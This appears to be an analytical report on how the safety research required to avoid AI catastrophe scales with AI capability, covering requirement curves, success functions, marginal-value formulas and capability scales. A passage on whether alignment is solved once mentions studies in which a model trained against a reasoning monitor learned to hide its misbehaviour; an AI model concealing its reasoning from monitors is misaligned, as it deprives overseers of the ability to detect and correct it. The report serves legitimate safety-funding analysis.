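# How required AI safety effort depends on AI capability: the main functional forms and what each implies

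## Required safety effort and the value of one more unit

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Part of it is alignment, which tries to make systems pursue what their developers intend. Other parts test systems for dangerous behaviour or limit the damage they could do. Capability research makes the systems more powerful. A funder considering one more researcher-year of safety work would want to know how much it would lower the probability of catastrophe. In this report, that reduction is called the marginal value.

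The value of one more researcher-year of safety work depends on how many the problem requires. Another adds nothing if the problem requires a few thousand and researchers have already put them in, and almost nothing if it requires ten million, because the total would still fall far short. The requirement may also grow as AI systems become more powerful, so a total that was enough last year may not be enough this year.

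Published estimates of the value of extra safety work often leave out AI capability. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated that one extra early-career researcher does as much good as someone who donates about $5 million a year to the global-health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Hazem has since found errors in some inputs and endorses the post only as an illustration. The estimate assumes that each doubling of cumulative safety research cuts the risk by 5%, an effect Hazem says nobody has measured. It uses the same 5% whether AI systems are weak or far beyond human ability.

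### The terms

Capability, C, is how powerful AI systems are. It has no agreed natural unit, so Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, suggests measuring a capability level by the amount of work one would expect it to take to reach that level. Safety effort, S, is also measured by inputs, so both can be expressed in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. Both are running totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have so far put 100,000 researcher-years into capability and 2,000 into safety. Then C = 100,000 and S = 2,000.

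The requirement curve, R(C), is the safety effort needed to keep risk at some accepted level when capability is C. Suppose the requirement at C = 100,000 is 20,000 researcher-years and the field's actual safety effort, S, is 2,000. The effort ratio, S/R(C), is then 0.1. The safety tax, S/C, is 2%, and meeting the requirement would take a tax of R(C)/C, or 20%.

A success function converts the effort ratio into a probability of avoiding catastrophe. The crudest is a step function, which makes catastrophe certain if the ratio is below 1 and impossible otherwise. In the example, it gives a zero probability of avoiding catastrophe. A more gradual function might give 9% at a ratio of 0.1 and 50% at a ratio of 1.

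Some writers use "tax" differently. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) uses it for the capability that a model loses when its developers make it safe. Young defines the tax rate geometrically, as the overlap between the direction inside the model that encodes safety and the directions that encode its abilities. The rate runs from 0 (gains in safety reduce no ability) to 1 (every gain in safety reduces some ability). It describes one finished model, so a field could need a large S/C to discover a method whose tax in Young's sense is zero.

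*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an actor is safe if and only if its safety range, the capability level it can develop or deploy safely, is above its capability frontier, the level it has reached so far. On the requirement curve, the safety range is the value of C at which R(C) equals the safety effort already done. If the required tax were 20% at every level, the 2,000 researcher-years in the example would make capability safe up to 10,000, and the frontier would be ten times that level.

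### Problems that end and problems that do not

People sometimes talk about AI safety as an alignment problem that researchers can stop working on once they solve it. They also talk about it as a tax, a share of resources that developers permanently devote to safety. Cotton-Barratt's essay treats both views as special cases of a single curve.

A once-and-done problem has a clean solution that takes almost no effort to reapply. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of data loss on noisy channels, and fire-resistant materials work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Required safety effort rises until someone finds the solution and then stays flat. For an ongoing problem, required effort rises for as long as the technology develops. Cotton-Barratt's example is computer security, where each advance in the underlying infrastructure opens new routes of attack. Most real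 cases mix the two. Error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency slightly, and individual security holes often have clean fixes even though new holes keep appearing.

Cotton-Barratt draws the curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary axes make it hard to compare eras in which investment differs by orders of magnitude, and they can lead readers to assume that the right tax is near 100%. On logarithmic axes, a constant tax t, meaning S = tC, becomes log S = log C + log t. This is a line at 45 degrees, and changing the tax only shifts it up or down. If the requirement curve stays below the 10% line, developers who always spend ten cents on safety for each dollar on capability will have done enough. If the curve is flat, the required tax falls as capability investment grows. For example, a constant requirement of 20,000 researcher-years is a 20% tax when C is 100,000 and a 0.2%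 tax when C is 10 million. If the curve is steeper than 45 degrees, the required tax rises as capability investment grows. Cotton-Barratt expects neither pattern to last for AI, with the required tax peaking at some intermediate level of capability investment.

Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a family of contours, each showing the safety effort needed to hold risk at a given level as capability grows. Someone who expects the world's safety tax to be 3% can follow the 3% line and read off the risk from the contours it crosses. The contours are close together where engineers understand a problem well and extra safety is mostly redundancy against accidents. They are far apart where nobody knows how hard the problem is, which Cotton-Barratt thinks may be the case for AI. They may move closer together as evidence comes in, but only if developers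 can tell whether they have dealt with the problem.

### What one more unit is worth

That uncertainty about difficulty is what gives a marginal unit its value. Suppose the effort that capability C really demands is R(C) multiplied by an unknown factor X. If X = 1 the best guess was right, and if X = 3 the problem is three times as hard. Let f be the probability density of X, and F the probability that X falls below a given value. The field avoids catastrophe when S is at least R times X, in other words when X is no greater than S/R. So the probability of success is F(S/R), and differentiating with respect to S gives

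marginal value = f(S/R) / R

The numerator is the density of belief at the current level of effort, which reflects how likely it is that the true requirement lies just above that level, where the next unit would meet it. The formula divides by R because one researcher-year is a smaller fraction of a larger requirement.

An earlier analysis, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, covers a special case of this, in which a problem is solved once resources reach a threshold and any smaller amount achieves nothing. When the threshold can't be estimated even to within a factor of ten, it proposes treating every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y as equally likely. After z units, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is then 1/(zw), where w is the natural logarithm of y/x. If difficulty in the running example ranges from a hundredth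 of R to a hundred times R, then w is 9.2, and at S = 2,000 one more researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 54 in a million.

R does not appear in that answer, which counts against the claim that the value of research depends on the requirement. Cotton-Barratt had already made the same point in a 2014 sequel, where the value of a marginal unit is a tractability factor times the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, divided by the resources spent so far. The guess at the total work needed affects only the tractability factor, and does so logarithmically. Raising the upper limit of that guess from 100 to 10,000 times current spending, with the same overall chance of success, only halves the value.

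This reassurance applies only while current effort lies inside the plausible range, as Cotton-Barratt notes. It also assumes that the range stays fixed, which suits problems that people need to solve only once, as the earlier post describes them. If the requirement changes with capability, the range changes too. In the example, the range runs from 200 to 2 million researcher-years, and the field's 2,000 falls inside it. If capability growth multiplied the requirement by sixteen, the range would start at 3,200, and one more researcher-year on top of the same 2,000 would add no value.

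### The logistic success function

A range with hard edges is an odd thing to believe in. A smoother choice lets the logarithm of difficulty follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on R, which gives

p = S^k / (S^k + R^k)

Here R is the effort at which the risk is 50%, and accepting less risk multiplies R by a constant. A larger exponent k means less uncertainty about how much effort is required. With k = 1, there is a 90% chance that the true requirement lies between R/19 and 19R. With k = 3, the 90% range is R/2.7 to 2.7R.

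The marginal value follows in two steps. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (S/R)^k, so the logarithm of the odds is k(ln S − ln R), and one more unit of effort raises it by k/S. A small rise in log-odds raises the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Hence

marginal value = k p (1 − p) / S

In words, the value of another unit depends on how much work researchers have already done and on how close the contest is. The term p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter at even odds and shrinks to nothing when success or failure is nearly certain. The requirement has not vanished. It sits inside p, and how much it matters depends on k. With S held at 2,000 researcher-years:

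| Even-odds requirement R | p, k = 1 | Marginal value, k = 1 (per million) | p, k = 3 | Marginal value, k = 3 (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | 41 | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 125 | 50% | 375 |
| 20,000 | 9% | 41 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 4.9 | 0.0001% | 0.0015 |

A tenfold error in the requirement R, from 2,000 to 20,000, changes the estimated value of one more unit of safety effort by a factor of three when beliefs about the difficulty are vague and by a factor of 250 when they are fairly precise. The reassurance Cotton-Barratt draws from the logarithm therefore holds only when beliefs are vague. Anyone who claims to know the difficulty to within a factor of three needs an accurate estimate of R.

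Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) divides the whole field's chance of averting disaster by its headcount. A commenter objected that this overstates what one more person adds, and thought 500 people would have a lot more than half the chance of 1,000. By the same formula, the marginal value under the logistic function is k(1 − p) times the average. With k = 1, it is always below the average, so the commenter is right. With k = 3, it is above the average whenever p is below two thirds, because early effort mostly makes later effort more effective.

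It also gives the spacing of the contours. Cutting risk to 1% takes 99 times the effort needed for 50% risk when k = 1, and 4.6 times when k = 3. A constant k makes the contours parallel on logarithmic axes, so reproducing Cotton-Barratt's narrowing contours would require k to rise as evidence arrives.

A model of AI competition can use a logistic formula without including a curve for how much safety effort each level of capability requires. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a logistic formula to model which of two countries wins the race to superintelligence. Whatever the system's capability, the winner then avoids catastrophe with a probability equal to the safety policy it chose, which is set at 0.85 for a country that races.

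### Keeping up

To say how the requirement moves, a convenient family of curves is

R(C) = a C^b

where a sets the scale and b is the requirement exponent. On Cotton-Barratt's axes this is a straight line with slope b. An exponent of 0 is a fixed requirement, 1 is a constant tax, and with anything above 1 no fixed percentage is enough forever. If the requirement is 20,000 researcher-years today and capability doubles, it stays at 20,000 with b = 0, becomes 40,000 with b = 1 and 80,000 with b = 2. Read sideways, as Carlsmith's safety range, b = 2 means that safety effort must quadruple to double the capability level that is safe.

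The logarithm of the effort ratio is ln S − ln a − b ln C, so the ratio's growth rate is the growth rate of S minus b times the growth rate of C. The ratio rises only if safety effort grows more than b times as fast as capability, which is the keep-up condition.

Rough figures exist for both rates. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025 and found growth of about 21% a year, and a commenter there estimated capability-side growth at 30 to 40%. Taken at face value and converted to continuous rates, these figures mean that the effort ratio rises only if b is below a threshold between 0.57 and 0.73. With a proportional requirement, the ratio would shrink by 7 to 14% a year.

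The numbers deserve little weight. They are headcounts, while S and C are cumulative, and they omit computing power, a large part of what goes into capability. The safety series also uses each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years and so understates growth. The third problem pushes the threshold up, while the first two could push it either way.

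The keep-up condition treats the two growth rates as independent, but they may not be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, laboratories race faster when safety work becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34% of the safety gain. If a 1% rise in safety effort raises capability by e%, the marginal value of safety effort is multiplied by 1 − be. With a fixed requirement, b is zero and the value is unchanged. With b = 2 and e = 0.3, the value falls by 60%, and once be exceeds 1, more safety work raises the risk. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's estimate, believes that much past safety research raised the risk by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding its development.

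## How the scale chosen for capability changes the curve

The keep-up condition depends on how fast capability grows, and the growth rates in use range from 30% to eightfold a year. Analysts get different rates because they count different things, so they also get different exponents for the same requirement.

If one analyst measures capability as C and another as D = C^m, with m above zero, both rank AI systems in the same order, so neither is wrong. Required safety effort of aC^b on the first scale becomes aD^(b/m) on the second. With b = 2 and m = 4, effort grows as the square of C but as the square root of D. A suitable m turns any positive exponent into any other. If instead D = ln C, the requirement becomes a e^(bD), which is exponential rather than a power law.

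### One requirement on several scales

When required safety effort and capability both grow exponentially, b is the growth rate of required effort divided by the growth rate of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that required effort doubles every year, though nobody has measured the real rate.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is eightfold growth a year and makes the exponent b one third. A chart by Dror Poleg reports METR's own fits as doubling times of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole series, which make b 0.35 and 0.52. If capability is measured by training compute instead, and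 compute grows about fivefold a year, b is 0.43.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Required effort doubles with every 14-point rise, so it is exponential in the index.

| Scale for capability | Growth in a year | Exponent if the requirement doubles yearly |
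|---|---|---|
| Capability researchers (the 30 to 40% estimate above) | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Training compute | 5 times | 0.43 |
| Task length | 8 times | 0.33 |
| Epoch index | 14 points | none; doubles every 14 points |

The same required safety effort grows faster than capability if capability is measured by the number of researchers, but more slowly if it is measured by the amount of compute.

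Some features of the curve are the same on any scale that keeps capability levels in the same order. A fixed requirement stays flat, and a requirement that peaks and then falls still does so. But a peak in the required tax, R(C)/C, which Cotton-Barratt expects for AI, may disappear. Suppose R grows as C^b, with b equal to 1.5 before the peak and 0.5 after it, so that the tax rises and then falls. On the scale D = C², the exponents are 0.75 and 0.25, so the tax, now R/D, falls throughout.

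The scale for capability also has no effect on what one more researcher-year is worth today, because k p(1 − p)/S contains no C. The scale matters when projecting the requirement to more capable systems, where it is easy to mistakenly take b from one scale and the growth rate from another. Someone who thinks the requirement is proportional to compute but uses the growth rate of task length will conclude that safety effort must grow eightfold a year, when their assumption implies fivefold. The threshold for b in the previous section, 0.57 to 0.73, applies only to headcounts. With safety effort growing 21% a year, the threshold is 0.12 against compute and 0.09 against task length.

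### Task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them. For each model, it then fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. Hours have a true zero, so "twice as long" is meaningful and an exponent is well defined. Hours are also easy for a layperson to picture.

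Errors in the human times affect the estimated task lengths more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the spread between people, however, changed the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would barely change b, which depends only on growth rates, but the requirement for a model of a given length would be off by a factor of about 1.3 (the cube root of 2.3). ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

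Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If required safety effort follows difficulty, an exponent estimated from models with time horizons in the flat stretch will be too low for later models.

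In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To put an upper bound on a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's David Rein called the resulting measurement "extremely noisy". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Their update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Changing the tasks can also shift old results. This happened when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 earlier models on a larger suite, though most new values stayed within the old margins of error.

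The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects the lengths to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A safety requirement driven by skill at persuasion or biology may have little to do with performance on these tasks.

### Index scores

An index can place models from different years and with different strengths on one scale, which makes it good for spotting changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how Epoch builds one for mathematics. A statistical model assigns each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the gap between them. Each added unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of success on a given question by a constant. Epoch then rescales ability so that Claude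 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on its main index.

Those anchors are a convention, and any exponent calculated from the scores depends on them. If the requirement doubles every 14 points, its local exponent (the percentage rise in the requirement for a 1% rise in the score) is the score times 0.0495. For GPT-5 that gives 7.4. Had Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at zero and kept the size of a point, GPT-5 would score 20 and the exponent would be about 1, though the danger would be the same. On an index, growth in the requirement should be stated as points per doubling, which doesn't depend on where the zero is.

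A capability index behaves roughly like the logarithm of task length. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, task length doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure.

Epoch finds that capability rises 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and 6 points a year for the earlier kind. A requirement that doubles every 14 points would double in one year at the faster pace and in 2.3 years at the slower one. Epoch warns that its evidence of acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about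 a year of earlier data to compare.

### Effects on real work

Real effects ought to be the best scale for a safety requirement, because danger depends on what systems can do outside a test, but they are also the hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Staff may also give agents a different mix of tasks as the models improve, so some of the change in the success rate may come from the tasks rather than the models.

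Naam converts such data into task lengths, which are far shorter than those from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. A constant gap would change only a, the scale of the requirement curve. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would change b. If the length of real tasks doubled once a year instead of three times, the requirement in the example would be proportional to capability.

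Research speed is another possible scale for capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If research speed doubles in a year, b is 1. But METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, so b could be anywhere from 2.6 to 0.6. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in the same investigation, staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

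Speed also fails to distinguish between the capabilities of models from March 2024 to October 2025, because METR uses that whole period as its baseline and counts every model in it as a speed of 1. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 on Epoch's index and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9, but if Sonnet 4.5 were harder to keep safe than Claude 3 Opus, the speed scale would show required safety effort rising with no rise in capability.

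### Inputs, and the units of safety effort

Inputs are a poor measure of what a system can do, but they are the only one of these scales on which S/C is a percentage. A laboratory that knows the required tax is 20% can divide its staff or money accordingly. It could do little with a requirement of 500 researcher-years for each hour of task length unless it also knew what resources each hour of task length takes.

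Input scales have the weakness that the same input produces more capability in some years than in others. According to report findings quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If required safety effort had doubled every year before the acceleration, that growth would have fitted either compute or the benchmark index equally well. If the requirement follows compute, it would keep doubling each year. If it follows the index, it would now grow by a factor of 3.7 a year (2 to the power of 1.9), or between 2.8 and 7 across the interval.

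Cotton-Barratt's definition of capability, the expected work needed to reach a level, avoids some of this because it does not depend on what anyone actually spent. But expectations can change. If a new training method halves the expected work for a system, its C falls from 100,000 researcher-years to 50,000, and a requirement of 20,000 becomes a 40% tax instead of 20%, even though the system is as dangerous as before. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks something similar has happened, and that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more effort.

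The units for safety effort have the same problem. Researcher-years are easy to count, and OpenAI reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026. Some of that increase came from staff moving over from other work, so the company's total research effort rose by less. The amount of work done in a researcher-year also changes. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that agents now put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher per day, up from 0.5. Agents fail at many of the tasks, so this does not make each researcher eleven times as productive, but a headcount would not reflect the change.

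Measuring effort in compute counts agents and experiments but not human thinking, so it suits tests on large models better than theory. Money covers both people and machines, so it is the natural unit for a funder. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. But a dollar buys more computing each year, so a constant budget is not constant effort. The exchange rate between people and compute is also partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount to keep their agents for three months.

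Funders want knowledge, which can be measured by how much it reduces the risk. Unlike the other units, this measure accounts for the quality of research. But it can't be read from a budget, and defining it requires a model of the risk.

Measuring both safety and capability work by their inputs therefore allows a fair comparison only while the productivity of each changes at the same rate. Suppose each advance in capability needs a proportional advance in safety, and developers must spend 20 cents on safety for every new dollar they spend on capability. If AI tools then double what a dollar of capability work achieves, but raise what a dollar of safety work achieves by only 20%, developers must spend 33 cents instead. On an input scale, required safety effort then appears to grow faster than capability.

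There is some reason to expect such a gap. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, but much safety research depends on judgment. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tests are thin evidence about a whole field, and the 33 cents would come back down if models got better at this kind of work.

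## Fixed requirements, where alignment is solved once

The simplest requirement curve is flat, and it avoids most of these measurement problems because it stays flat on every capability scale. Suppose aligning AI takes a fixed but unknown amount of work, D researcher-years. Until researchers have done that much, they have nothing that works. Once they have done it, their solution works for every later system, however capable. So R(C) = D at every C, and the requirement exponent is 0.

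The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, appears to see alignment as a problem to be solved once, and some published cost-effectiveness estimates implicitly assume the same. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes MIRI's call to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann thinks that time will never come and that safety will need work for as long as people use AI.

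### When one solution is enough

A problem stays solved only if the method keeps working as the technology advances and takes little effort to apply. It also helps a great deal if nobody is trying to defeat the method.

Error-correcting codes meet all these conditions. The best known, the Hamming code, sends seven bits for every four bits of data, and if noise flips any one of the seven, the receiver can work out which and flip it back. A longer version sends 127 bits for every 120, which makes the message less than 6% longer. The code works as well for a film as for a telegram. But it relies on the noise being random. If each bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, two flips land in the same seven-bit block about once in 48,000 blocks. Someone who could choose which bits to flip would flip two in every block, and the receiver would get every block wrong. Codes that correct more flips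 need more extra bits, so the required safety effort would rise with the strength of the attacker.

Fire-resistant construction comes close to being a problem solved once, since fire, unlike an attacker, doesn't look for weak points. But tall buildings bring problems that can't be solved with concrete, such as evacuating people from the fortieth floor.

Computer security fails because attackers look for another hole when a programmer closes one for good, for example by making a program check the length of its input.

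Whether alignment can be solved once, as with concrete, or needs ongoing effort, as with computer security, depends on the kind of safety work. If developers could train a system to want what they want, they would have no opponent. If they instead monitor a system that may want something else, the opponent remains and gets more capable with each generation. Großmann cites studies in which training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning encouraged the model to hide its misbehaviour. These studies are good evidence that monitoring needs ongoing effort, but much weaker evidence that training can't provide a lasting solution.

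Großmann also cites a proof by Agarwal that no algorithm can decide, for every sufficiently general AI system, whether it meets an alignment standard on all inputs. Großmann acknowledges that this is a worst-case result. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, but programmers often write programs that they can prove will stop. A lasting solution would only have to cover the systems that developers build with it.

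The objection that alignment has a moving target is harder to dismiss, because human values change and AI may itself change them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that optimising an AI system for any fixed statement of human values is not enough once the system becomes more capable and autonomous, and that the values need continual revision. One reply is that researchers could work out just once how to make AI follow people's current wishes, even if those wishes keep changing. Großmann says of a related proposal, to choose principles through a fair process, that people would still have to decide what counts as fair. Some of this work looks permanent, though it may take little effort compared with the original solution.

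Plans to automate alignment research usually assume that each new generation of AI will need more of this research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) models development as a series of AI agents, with each generation helping researchers align the next. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage. In this model, a fixed requirement is the special case where, after some generation, aligning the next one takes no new research.

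### Why ignorance suggests a logarithm

Cotton-Barratt's posts of 2014 and 2015 deal with problems such as designing an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture. Someone with no idea how hard such a problem is should hold the same beliefs whether they count the work in researcher-years or researcher-months, and Cotton-Barratt points out that this leads to a power law. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) had already used a power law, the Pareto distribution, to predict when AI researchers would have a clear path to human-level AI. Under this distribution, after z units of work without success, the next unit has a chance α/z of succeeding. It is hard to see how to derive α from first principles.

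The log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold range of difficulty the same probability, is an easier power law to use. Over all positive numbers the probabilities would add up to infinity, so it needs lowest and highest plausible difficulties, L and U. Cotton-Barratt argues that someone who is really unsure would put no more than about 30% on any tenfold range. On a logarithmic scale, their beliefs would form a wide, low hump, and a flat line stays within about a factor of two of it over the central range. Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that anyone's real beliefs have sharp edges at L and U.

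The chance that safety effort S is enough is then ln(S/L)/ln(U/L). Its derivative is the same marginal value as before, now in terms of S, L and U:

marginal value = 1 / (S ln(U/L))

Suppose solving alignment takes between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, with a 25% chance for each of the four factors of ten in that range. If researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work, there is a 25% chance that this is enough. Another 100 researcher-years raises the chance by ln(1.01)/ln(10,000), which is 0.11 percentage points.

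If researchers know that the problem is still unsolved, they can rule out every requirement below 10,000 researcher-years. The same probability is then spread over three factors of ten instead of four, so the extra 100 researcher-years adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of a solution. This estimate fits the Goldbach conjecture, because mathematicians would recognise a proof. It fits alignment less well, because a method might already work without anyone being sure that it will hold for much more capable systems.

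Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years adds 7.5 percentage points, and so does going from 20,000 to 40,000. If the problem is known to be unsolved, the first doubling adds 10 points, which is also the baseline in Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Kwa argues that a problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the effort for a 10% chance of success, and that most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and Kwa thinks important problems that easy are rare.

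The 10,000 researcher-years is an illustrative total. Cotton-Barratt gives a formula for the total effort in a field that grows at a steady rate. With the 600 technical safety researchers and 21% annual growth mentioned earlier, the formula gives about 3,500 researcher-years by the end of 2025, and the total would reach 10,000 in about 2031.

For preventing a catastrophe, S in the formula is the total safety research done by the time AI becomes dangerous, which may be far more than today's total. If other people will have raised it to 40,000 researcher-years by then, an extra 100 adds only 0.027 points. The extra work adds the same amount whether someone does it now or just before AI becomes dangerous, because old work never stops counting. Faster capability growth does harm only by bringing that date forward.

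In Cotton-Barratt's own applications, by contrast, the benefit of research is getting a solution sooner. The fusion example assumes $5 billion of spending a year, a solution worth $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then yields roughly $22 of benefit. This calculation suits a technology that is valuable whenever it arrives, but an alignment solution has no value if it arrives after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

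### Harder problems with the same marginal value

The formula depends only on the ratio of L to U, so extra work is often worth just as much on a harder problem. The table keeps safety effort at 10,000 researcher-years and multiplies both ends of the difficulty range by ten from each row to the next.

| Range of difficulty (researcher-years) | Chance that 10,000 is enough | Gain from 100 more (percentage points) | Gain if the problem is known to be unsolved |
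|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 million | 50% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 to 10 million | 25% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 to 100 million | 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 to 1 billion | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The next 100 researcher-years solve the problem only if D lies between 10,000 and 10,100. Each factor of ten in D has a quarter of the probability wherever the range starts, so the chance of this is the same in the first three rows. An optimist and a pessimist about alignment can therefore disagree widely about the odds of success and still agree on how much another researcher would improve them.

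They agree less if they know the problem is unsolved. The optimist expected success by now and has to spread the remaining probability over a shorter range, so in the third row the next unit is worth twice as much to the optimist as to the pessimist.

In the last row, the range starts above the current total, so an extra 100 researcher-years adds nothing if the total otherwise stays at 10,000. If other people will raise the total to 200,000 before AI becomes dangerous, the extra 100 would still add 0.005 points.

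### A threshold in capability

A fixed safety requirement is different from an unknown level of capability beyond which disaster strikes. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the second. Two firms advance a technology, and the chance of disaster at each step depends on how far the leader has got. The risk comes only from development, so once both firms stop, they face no further danger and keep earning profits from what they have built. If the chance of disaster is the same at every step, the firms learn nothing about the next step from having come this far safely.

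The model contains no safety research. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety effort on the vertical axis, a fixed requirement is a horizontal line, and developers are safe anywhere above it. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold is a vertical line, and developers are safe anywhere to its left, however little safety work they have done. MIRI's proposal uses both lines, since developers would stay to the left of the vertical line until researchers had done enough safety work to be above the horizontal one.

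The natural way to add safety research to Fudenberg and Koh's model is to let it lower the hazard at each level of technology. They prove that a lower hazard can raise, and never reduces, the level beyond which neither firm will go. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per unit of technology. Two equally advanced firms have a reason to continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, so they stop after 3.5 units, with a 22% chance of having avoided disaster. If safety research halves the hazard at every level, the firms continue for 5.2 units, and their chance of having avoided disaster falls to 17%.

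This result assumes that both firms go as far as the model allows and that the hazard grows exponentially. But it shows that the harm from racing depends heavily on which threshold is the real one. Under a fixed safety requirement, the same racing would do harm only if the firms reached dangerous capability before researchers had finished the safety work.

### If alignment is many problems

A commenter on Kwa's post doubted that alignment is "one problem" and thought this made it especially hard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) splits alignment into several sub-problems. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who use the term often disagree about what they are trying to align. In one usage, a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users set, and alignment in this sense would take continued work for as long as models take on new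 tasks.

Cotton-Barratt replies that returns are again logarithmic in a field made up of many separate problems, if their difficulties are spread evenly over several factors of ten and the harder problems are no more useful to solve than the easier ones. Solving all the problems in one tenfold range then takes about ten times as much work as solving those in the range below, for the same benefit. This holds roughly even when researchers choose their problems badly. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. Under logarithmic returns, the value of another unit of work would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In the simulation it fell by a factor of 1.4, or 1.9 with 200 problems.

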